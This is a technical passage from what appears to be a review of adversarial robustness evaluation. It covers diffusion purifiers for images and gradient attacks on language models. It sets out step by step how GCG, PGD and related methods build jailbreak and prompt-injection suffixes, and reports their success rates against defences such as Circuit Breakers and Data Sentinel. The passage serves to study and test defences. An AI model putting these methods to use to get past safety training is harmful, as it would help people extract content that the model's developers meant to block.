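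The same image can get a different label each time it is purified, so the measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an attacked image gets the correct label with probability $p$ in each independent run. If only one run is scored, the image counts as correct with probability $p$. Under a worst-of-$N$ rule, it counts as correct only if all $N$ runs are correct, which happens with probability $p^N$. A majority vote over many runs is nearly always correct if $p$ is clearly above one half, and nearly always wrong if $p$ is clearly below one half and the errors agree on one label.

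| Probability $p$ of the correct label | Single run | Worst of ten | Majority of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 3% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 0.01% | 1% |

For an image at 0.70, the rule alone moves the score from 3% to 100%. Kassis and colleagues defend the worst-of-$N$ rule by arguing that someone sending spam or phishing messages can resubmit the same input, which Lucas and colleagues call the "Nag Factor". Kassis and colleagues consider a single run unreliable and propose majority voting as a better way to deploy a purifier. Voting changes the defence as well as the score, since the defender has to purify every input several times. In their tests, purifying one copy of an image took 5.3 seconds, ten copies took 6.5 seconds and 128 copies took 26.5 seconds.

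Their main comparison used a large CIFAR-10 classifier, WideResNet-70-16, with a budget of 8/255, ten purified copies and 256 test images:

| Purifier and gradient | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, identity | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure, earlier "full" gradient | 36.9% | – |
| DiffPure, corrected gradient | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, identity | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP, earlier "full" gradient | 31.1% | – |
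| GDMP, corrected gradient | 7.0% | 16.8% |

The earlier "full" gradients come from DiffHammer's evaluation. Attacks using them did worse than attacks that ignored the purifier, which strongly suggests that something was wrong with the gradients. However, that evaluation also used PGD, while Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack.

The gradient and the scoring rule have effects of similar size. Replacing the identity gradient with the corrected one lowers DiffPure's accuracy by 16 points under the worst-of-ten rule and by 33 points under the majority rule. Replacing the majority rule with worst-of-ten lowers it by 39 points with the identity gradient and by 22 with the corrected one. Nie and colleagues originally reported 70.6%, using a single run, the adjoint gradient and a smaller classifier, so the gap between that figure and 17.2% combines the effects of changing the gradient, the scoring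 rule and the classifier.

Under the single-run rule, several groups now agree on DiffPure. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10 at 8/255, Lee and Kim measured 46.8% robust accuracy with the surrogate, and Kassis and colleagues measured 48.0% with exact gradients. The exact gradient gained nothing over the surrogate, though its attack used only 10 steps and the surrogate's used 200. Against a majority vote of ten, the surrogate left 43.8% and the exact gradient 39.5%. Kassis and colleagues call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, but the difference is 11 images out of 256. For an unguided purifier, the surrogate looks like a reasonable choice when exact gradients take too long.

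The corrected gradient also removed most of the apparent benefit of attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. With it, DiffHammer and a similar attack, DiffAttack, came within about one percentage point of the standard attack against DiffPure with majority voting. On GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly weaker than the standard attack, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with 16.8%.

MimicDiffusion illustrates both effects. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack without second derivatives gets no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance terms in the gradient and reduced this to 2.7%, but they counted an image as broken if any of 128 copies failed. By majority vote, accuracy was 25.8%, still far below the original claim. The vote is the fairer comparison because it does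 not penalise a defence for occasional random errors.

### The case against counting the first failure

The worst-of-ten results lack a matching baseline because Kassis and colleagues compute clean accuracy from one purification per image, even where they compute robust accuracy from ten. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 89.1% with one purification and 92.2% by majority vote over 128, so some of its errors on clean images are random. A worst-of-ten rule would lower clean accuracy to about 65% without any attack if those errors were spread evenly over the images that the vote gets right, but would hardly change it if they were concentrated on a few images. Applying the same rule to clean images would measure this effect.

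The attack also tests ten copies of the image after each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first success, so an image may have to survive 1,000 purifications. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, argue that stopping at the first random state under which the defense fails can overstate the attack's success. They therefore separate the attack from the evaluation. Their attack uses checkpointed gradients and saves its adversarial images, and a second program purifies those images again with new noise.

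Du and colleagues rescored DiffAttack in this way. DiffAttack had reported 46.9% accuracy for DiffPure. With fresh noise, accuracy rose to 55.5% with one purification per image and 61.6% with predictions combined over 50 purifications. Under Du and colleagues' own attack, accuracy was 45.7% with one purification and 42.8% with 50. Combining predictions therefore helps the defence when most attacked images still have a better than even chance of getting the correct label, and hurts it when most have a lower chance.

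Du and colleagues' 42.8% is fairly close to the 39.5% and 47.7% that Kassis and colleagues obtained from majority votes of 10 and 128 copies, despite the different classifier. Excluding worst-of-$N$ scores, the recent exact-gradient attacks leave DiffPure with roughly 40% to 48% accuracy, well below the original claim but far from total failure. Which score matters in practice depends on whether an attacker can keep resubmitting an image.

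### An attack with a perceptual limit

Kassis and colleagues also present an attack that makes DiffPure and GDMP fail almost completely, even under majority voting. Its results are not comparable with those above because it limits perturbations to an LPIPS distance of 0.05 instead of using an $\ell_\infty$ budget. LPIPS measures visual similarity using the features of a neural network.

The attack passes the image through a chain of filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours, and learns separate filter weights for every pixel. This produces smooth changes over wide areas. The purifier's noise hides these changes less well than it hides fine pixel-level patterns. Majority-vote accuracy fell to about 3% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, and to between 0% and 0.4% for GDMP on CIFAR-10 and for both purifiers on ImageNet. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was 0.8%.

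These results are relevant to whether a person would notice the change, which is arguably the more realistic concern. They do not measure robustness at 8/255, because the attack can change individual pixels by more than that. Kassis and colleagues took the 0.05 threshold from earlier work and did not run a study with human viewers.

### Newer purifiers and how their designers test them

Purification is still worth working on because it protects an existing classifier without retraining it and, unlike adversarial training, does not require choosing a type of perturbation in advance. Many defenders have also adopted stronger tests, though others have taken shortcuts. *ADBM* (2024) retested DiffPure with checkpointed gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step before proposing its own purifier. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), by contrast, used five draws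 and only five denoising steps in its attack.

The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of defenses. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarial training did better than purification under PGD with EOT, but worse under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT because DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD.

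Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, adjust the amount of noise to each image, adding less to images that already look clean. They tested DiffPure with and without this change, using both the surrogate and the identity:

| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | Clean | Surrogate with EOT | Identity BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
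| DiffPure | 89.7% | 48.0% | 81.9% |
| DiffPure with adjusted noise | 93.3% | 48.6% | 82.1% |

The improvement in clean accuracy is real, but the gain in robust accuracy is about the size of the variation between runs. The identity approximation overstates robustness by more than 30 points in both rows. Sun and colleagues also measured 36.7% for GDMP under their surrogate attack, while Lee and Kim measured 24.1% with the same classifier and budget. A surrogate score therefore depends on how the evaluator sets up the sampler and the short process, and means little without those details.

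Some of the newest work still uses the identity approximation. *NADD* (2026) uses a purifier with only 38 steps, short enough for full gradients, and uses the surrogate where full gradients are impractical. But it compares itself with other purification methods using BPDA with EOT. Given the table above, that comparison could easily rank the purifiers by their distance from the identity instead of their robustness. Short purifiers are much easier to test properly. Räber and colleagues, whose trained U-Net had failed against a diffusion purifier, differentiated through every step of a nine-step one and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 PGD iterations.

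Another group of defences replaces the fixed sequence of denoising steps with an optimisation loop. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, denoise the current image $x_i$ at several noise levels, combine the results into a target $T(x_i)$, and move the image towards that target. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, the update is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + 2\eta\left(T(x_i) - x_i\right)$$

The code treats the target as a constant while it computes this update, which saves a pass through the denoiser. If an attacker backpropagated through the code as written, the target would still be treated as a constant, and the Jacobian of each step would be $(1-2\eta)I$ instead of the correct $(1-2\eta)I + 2\eta J_T(x_i)$. For a step size below one half, the product over all steps is a positive multiple of the identity. Since PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, the attack would become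 identity BPDA, although the attacker believes it follows the full gradient.

Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks which omit such terms can severely overstate the robustness of these defences. Their own evaluation gives the attacker access to the full computation, averages over the randomness, and includes attacks from Kassis and colleagues' toolkit. They report higher robustness than earlier purifiers, particularly for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Their evaluation is stronger than those of most earlier defences, but they were testing a defence they designed.

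Purifiers for text have had even less testing. The 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found no published adaptive attack that had broken DiffuseDef or MaskPure, the two main diffusion-based text purifiers. It describes extending such attacks from images to text as straightforward, but an attacker who can backpropagate through a text purifier must still turn the gradient into word changes.

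## Attacks on text, where the input itself is discrete

In the attacks so far, a component of the defence blocked the gradient, and the attacker could change the input by any small amount. With text, the obstacle is the input itself. A language model is differentiable from its first layer to its last, but it accepts only tokens, the words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can replace one token with another but can't change a token slightly.

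There is usually no budget $\epsilon$ either. The attacker can typically choose every token of a short passage, often a suffix of about 20 tokens after a fixed request. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email. Evaluators report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker usually picks a target output and minimises its negative log-probability:

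$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{target} \mid x)$$

A lower loss is therefore better for the attacker, the reverse of the convention for image classifiers.

### Where the gradient stops

The model represents each token by its index in the vocabulary, and uses that index to look up a row of the embedding matrix $W$. The lookup has no derivative with respect to the index, since there is no token number 4,017.3. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe the standard way round this. Write the token as a one-hot vector $e$, which is 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. The product $eW$ is the same row as before, and a matrix product is differentiable. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, the chain rule gives

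$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = \langle g, W_i\rangle$$

One backward pass gives this derivative exactly for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. But a small step away from a one-hot vector produces a mixture, such as 0.98 of one token and 0.02 of another, which the attacker cannot submit as text. The attacker has to switch to another one-hot vector, and the derivative only approximates the effect of that larger change because it gives the rate of change at the starting point.

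For example, suppose each token's embedding is a single number $v$, and the loss is $v^2 - v + 1$. The prompt currently contains the token with embedding 0, where the slope of the loss is −1.

| Token | Embedding | Loss | Change predicted by the gradient | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| A | 0.2 | 0.84 | −0.2 | −0.16 |
| B | 3 | 7.00 | −3.0 | +6.00 |
| C | −1 | 3.00 | +1.0 | +2.00 |

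The gradient ranks B first because B is far away in the right direction, but B overshoots the minimum and is the worst choice. The prediction for A is nearly correct because the jump is short.

Mixtures of tokens mislead the attacker in another way. A mixture of five sixths the current token and one sixth B has an embedding of 0.5 and a loss of 0.75, lower than the loss of any real token. If the attacker then keeps only the token with the largest weight, the result is the current token again, with its loss of 1. This difference between the relaxed loss and the discrete loss is the main difficulty for the methods that follow.

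### Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, search for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Their method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), keeps a matrix $\Theta$ with a score for every token at every position. Sampling a token from these scores would block the gradient, so GBDA uses a smooth stand-in for the sample, the Gumbel-softmax:

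$$\tilde\pi_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}$$

Here $\tilde\pi_{i,j}$ is the weight of token $j$ at position $i$, $g_{i,j}$ is noise from a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is the temperature. At each step, the attack draws the noise, feeds the model the weighted average of the token embeddings, and backpropagates the loss to $\Theta$.

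The temperature sets how closely the weights resemble a real token. With the noise set to zero and scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the weights are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17 at $T = 1$, and 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00 at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 1$ the model receives a blend unlike anything in its training data, and its loss on that blend may be a poor guide to its loss on real text. At $T = 0.1$ the input is almost a real token, but the gradient for other tokens can nearly vanish. The derivative of the third weight with respect to its own score falls from 0.14 at $T = 1$ to 0.0004 at $T = 0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, the weights become a step function of the scores, and the attacker faces the same problem as with the rounded pixel.

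A low temperature also doesn't make the attack settle on one text. With the noise included, the three tokens get the largest weight 46%, 37% and 17% of the time at every temperature. Guo and colleagues therefore draw real texts from the finished distribution and test each on the model, until one works or they reach a limit. Repeated draws are often necessary even when the distribution is quite concentrated. If the most likely token at each of 20 positions had a probability of 95%, a draw would contain all 20 of them only 36% of the time.

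GBDA worked well on text classifiers. It cut the accuracy of BERT, an early transformer model, from 95.1% to 2.5% on a news-sorting task, even though its loss penalized clumsy wording and changes in meaning. The attack did much worse on chat models, where it had to make the model produce a particular output rather than just any wrong label.

### Projection to the nearest token

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, use a straight-through estimator. They wanted to find useful prompts for image generators and classifiers, but the method, PEZ, also works as an attack. It keeps a continuous copy $P$ of the prompt's embeddings. On the forward pass, it replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the continuous copy:

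$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'} L(P')$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Wen and colleagues took the idea of two sets of variables from the training of quantised networks. Some earlier methods for text projected after each step and discarded the continuous copy. They tended to get stuck, for the same reason that storing the rounded image makes an attack on a rounding defence get stuck.

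Optimising the embeddings freely and projecting once at the end is also unreliable. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found a single artificial embedding that disrupts a reasoning model, but projecting it to real tokens consistently broke the attack because the projection moved the embedding too far.

In the example with four tokens, PEZ with a learning rate of 0.04 moves the continuous copy to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12, which is closer to A than to the current token. The slope at A is still −0.6, so the copy keeps moving right until it passes 1.6 and projects to B. The slope there is 5, which moves the copy back towards A. From then on, PEZ spends about eight steps at A for every step at B. The published algorithm returns the last projection, so it could return B if it stops at the wrong step, unless the attacker keeps the best prompt found along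 the way.

### Projected gradient descent on relaxed tokens

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, optimise the token weights directly. At each position, the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Take a gradient step on the weights.
2. Project back onto the allowed set by subtracting one constant from every weight and setting negative results to zero. For example, (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0).
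3. If the weight is spread over too many tokens, concentrate it. The measure of spread is $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, which is 0 for a single token and 0.375 for weights of 0.75 and 0.25.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, run the model on that real text, and save the text if its loss is the lowest so far.

The two projections narrow the gap between relaxed and discrete loss, and the last step prevents the remaining gap from misleading the attacker. On one prompt, the projections reduced the candidates at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. Adding the concentration step lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, a difference less than the standard errors of about 0.01.

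Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GBDA and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that uses gradients to suggest token swaps. After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna 1.3 7B, a chat model from 2023, PGD had succeeded on 87% of prompts, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. With only 100 prompts, the four-point difference between PGD and GCG means little. The main argument for PGD is its speed, some of which comes from running 25 prompts in parallel and dividing the time among them. At 0.3 iterations per second, GCG completed about 18 iterations per prompt, against 500 in its original evaluation. It still succeeded on most prompts, so this model is a poor test of which attack is stronger.

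*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same loop but computes the loss from responses sampled from the model at each iteration. This addresses a different weakness, which is that making one fixed target string likely is only a proxy for making the model comply.

### Gradient-guided swaps with exact scoring

The other approach never evaluates a mixture. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked text classifiers by changing single characters. To estimate the effect of changing character $a$ to $b$ at a given position, they subtract two entries of the one-hot gradient:

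$$\Delta L(a \to b) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_a}$$

HotFlip needs only one forward and one backward pass to rank all possible changes, whereas scoring them exactly takes a forward pass for each. It combines several changes with a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partial solutions at each stage. It fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when an attack counted as a success only if the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label.

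HotFlip uses the estimates to choose the changes. As *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, explains, a later hybrid uses them only to draw up a shortlist and then measures the true loss of each candidate. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues turned this hybrid into GCG, the best-known gradient attack on chat models. Each iteration has four steps:

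1. Compute the one-hot gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Create 512 candidate suffixes, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, scoring every single swap would take 640,000 forward passes per iteration. In the small example, a shortlist of A and B would be enough, because exact scoring would reject B and keep A. With exact scoring, a wrong prediction wastes a forward pass but doesn't misdirect the attack. But exact scoring can't recover a good token that the gradient left off the shortlist.

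Zou and colleagues compared four methods on two models from 2023. They used 100 harmful strings, which the model had to reproduce exactly, and 100 harmful requests.

| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna-7B | Exact strings, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Requests, Vicuna-7B | Requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
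| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

GCG and AutoPrompt, which score real swaps, did far better than GBDA and PEZ, which follow a continuous gradient. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each run of GCG used 256,000 forward passes, while GBDA and PEZ optimised 16 prompts for 500 steps, or 8,000 forward and backward passes. Tuning also matters. Geisler and colleagues searched 128 configurations of GBDA and got 40% on a similar Vicuna model, against 4% here, although they scored success by matching patterns in the response. AutoPrompt had the same budget as GCG but got 25% against GCG's 88%, because it picks a single position in advance and tests swaps only there.

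### How well token gradients predict the true loss

Users of GCG have generally found its gradient a poor guide. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls it "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss, which is why the candidates need checking. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the ranking predicted by the gradient with the true ranking of the loss changes over 640 samples. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.044.

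They explain the low figure by the length of the jump. The gradient gives the first term of a Taylor expansion around the current token, and the error grows with the distance to the new one. *TAO-Attack* (2026) makes a related point: the dot product $\langle g, W_i\rangle$ rewards a token both for lying in the right direction and for being far away, so a distant and poorly aligned token can come first. Token B is a simple case of a jump that is too long. Li and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the distance:

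$$\langle g, W_i\rangle + \lambda\,\lVert W_i - v\rVert$$

where $v$ is the current embedding. With $\lambda = 10$, the agreement rose to 0.285. In the small example, any $\lambda$ above 1 ranks A ahead of B.

Li and colleagues' figure of 0.044 measures agreement only among tokens already on the shortlist, so it doesn't show that the gradient is useless. GCG picks from its shortlist at random and never uses the ranking within it. The gradient helps GCG if the shortlist contains more good swaps than a random selection from the whole vocabulary would.

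Cardoso and colleagues relied less on the gradient in a different task, searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Each swap in their method is equally likely to be guided by the gradient, as in GCG, or to take new tokens from the model's own predictions, which requires no gradient. The method consistently outperformed GCG, but it also starts from a beam search and keeps a more varied set of prompts, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the gradient. An evaluator can measure that value directly by running GCG once with random shortlists and the same number of forward passes, which is the text equivalent of replacing a suspect gradient with noise.

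Better use of the gradient still saves a lot of computation. Faster-GCG combines the distance penalty with a preference for higher-ranked tokens and a record of suffixes already tried, and needs 32,000 evaluations instead of 256,000. In a revised version of the paper, it succeeded on an average of 78.1% of requests across five open models, and on 88.7% for Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a predicted gradient. The prediction can be inexact because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

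### Gradients, search, reinforcement learning and people

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues had four kinds of attack available:

- GCG, as Zou and colleagues described it.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks, sees the responses and scores, and updates its weights to do better.
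- An evolutionary search, in which a language model with fixed weights rewrites the most promising earlier attempts.
- A competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They picked the attack that seemed most promising for each defence, so the results don't form a complete comparison. They used GCG on only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt. GCG succeeded on 96% of attempts, and reinforcement learning on 98%. On that defence the gradient attack was about as good as the alternative. The other results come from attacks that use no gradient of the target model:

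| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Training against harmful outputs | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injected instructions | Search | 96% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the input | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

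Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. They base this judgement on the size of the search space, the unpredictable effect of small changes in wording, and earlier experience with attacks that were slow and hard to tune. Their single result for GCG neither supports nor contradicts the judgement.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search, but not with a gradient attack, and the humans did better. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one participant succeeded on every scenario. However, this compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Among the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Repeated runs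 of the search might have closed the small gap between it and the best participant.

The success rate depended as much on the model as on the defence. Without a defence, the search succeeded in every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% on GPT-5 Mini. With Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model distinguish it, the search succeeded in 99% and 47% of scenarios, respectively. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

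### When a gradient attack on a language model fails

Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences, shows how misleading a failed gradient attack can be. It screens incoming text by asking a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring that text, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. The original evaluation included GCG and found that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. Reinforcement learning then found prefixes that passed the check and redirected the main model to the attacker's task. The model was over 80% accurate on that task, about the same as with no defence. The successful prefixes were ordinary sentences that redefined the task. To reach such a passage, GCG, which changes one token at a time, would have had to pass through many intermediate texts, each with a low enough loss.

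A failed GCG run shows only that one local search, with one loss, suffix length and budget, found no successful attack. It is weak evidence of robustness, and it doesn't show that the defence masks its gradient. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of masking for images, but it's fairly normal for text, because even an exact gradient is a poor predictor of how the loss changes when one token replaces another.

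Comparing the relaxed and discrete losses helps to locate the failure. If the attacker can't lower the loss even when free to choose any embeddings, including those of real tokens, then either the model is very robust or the gradient is broken, and the earlier remedies apply. If the relaxed loss falls but the discrete loss doesn't, the attack is failing at the last step, and the evaluator should switch to exact scoring or a search without gradients. Running the same attack on the undefended model is equally useful, because if GCG fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

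Diffusion language models can be hard to attack with gradients both because their input is discrete and because they produce text through many denoising steps, much as diffusion purifiers rebuild an image. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) adapts GCG to these models by using the gradient of a single randomly sampled denoising step instead of backpropagating through the whole process. It runs 50 optimisation steps, a tenth of the number in the original GCG, and compares suffixes of at most eight tokens. The attack can therefore run on one consumer graphics card, but a low success rate could result as easily from the one-step gradient, the short suffixes or the small number of optimisation steps as from the model's robustness.

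## Judging whether the attack was strong enough

An attack on an image or text model may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so an evaluator claiming that a defence works has to show that a better attack would be unlikely to lower the measured accuracy much. No attack can prove this, but a series of checks catches most known mistakes.

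### Four checks on a finished attack

The evaluator first gives the attack more steps, random draws and restarts, usually doubling each until robust accuracy stops falling. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original ten-step PGD test of an ensemble defence and measured 48% accuracy. With 100 steps, accuracy was 0%.

Restarts help when success depends on the starting point. If one run fools the model on a given image 5% of the time, 20 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 runs have a 99% chance. But more steps and restarts do little for an attack whose gradient is always zero, and such an attack appears to have converged because its loss never changes.

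The next check is therefore to change the loss and, if the attack uses BPDA, the substitute. Changing only the optimiser isn't enough. Mahmood and colleagues found that gradient masking affected all three iterative attacks they ran with the cross-entropy loss on ResNet-20 ballot classifiers. A version of PGD with momentum left one of these networks with 16% accuracy even when it could change any pixel to any value.

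Changing the loss can make an attack much stronger, but no loss is best for every defence. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. On defensive distillation, which produces extremely confident predictions, accuracy was 99% under attack with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. On a defence that detects and rejects adversarial inputs, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

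The evaluator should also attack the undefended model and try the resulting images on the defended one. If they work better than a direct attack, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples. If they fail, that is little evidence that the defence works, especially if the images barely fooled the undefended model. A classifier behind JPEG compression kept 74% accuracy on images from DeepFool, which does not optimise for a confident wrong prediction. Its accuracy was 51% on images from APGD and 1% under a BPDA attack through the compression.

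Finally, the evaluator combines the attacks image by image. For $n$ test images and a set of attacks $A$, the combined robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces, and the bracket is 1 if the model still labels it correctly and 0 otherwise. If two attacks each leave 30% accuracy but only 10% of images survive both, the combined figure is 10%. For a randomised defence, the evaluator should choose the best attack for each image using some random draws and score it using others. Otherwise, every added attack gives the model another chance to make an accidental mistake.

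### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators that automatically measure many of the known problems. Each detects one kind of failure and points to a fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very near the input | Averaging over random transformations or noise |
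| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model under attack but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
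| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation budget | A different loss |

The evaluator checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a few images before running the full attack, since either problem would make the run pointless. The evaluator can detect silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure only after the run. If none of these problems appears and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unconstrained attack on a few images.

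Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a common programming error, in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks).

They then repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each and applied the fixes:

| Defence | Original attack | Indicators triggered | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
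| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 1% |
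| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3% |

On k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack still triggered two indicators, a correct sign that a stronger attack was possible. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy below 1% on both versions they tested, using ten times as many random perturbations per step.

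Failure of an unconstrained attack is harder to interpret, because the attack can get stuck in a flat region far outside the real budget. This happened on the ballot classifier, which really was robust at 8/255. Unconstrained APGD runs also failed on six other published models, for between two and ten of the ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six robustness evaluations were unreliable, but that conclusion is too strong. Five of the models kept between 47% and 65% accuracy, which is plausible for adversarially trained networks. The sixth deserves much more suspicion because it kept 90% accuracy and the unconstrained attack failed on every image.

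Even if no check triggers, a better attack may still exist. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem with a known answer. They modify the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one. For each clean image $x_c$, the test runs as follows:

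1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget around $x_c$, and others exactly at distance $\epsilon$.
2. Run all of them through the defended network as far as its last layer, and save the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer to output 0 for the inner points, including $x_c$, and 1 for the boundary points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class network, starting from $x_c$, and record whether it finds an input that gets the label 1.

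Every boundary point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak. For example, PGD would stay at $x_c$ and fail if a rounding function made its gradient zero. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images.

The test is too easy if random guessing can pass it, which happens when many of the allowed inputs get the label 1. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random attack with about as many queries as the real one. They recommend starting with a very hard version of the test, where the decision boundary lies close to the planted points, and making it easier until the real attack nearly always succeeds. If the random attack then succeeds almost as often, passing the test is not evidence that the real attack is strong.

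Defences with a detector need two versions of the test, one where the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts and one where it has to find a planted example that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

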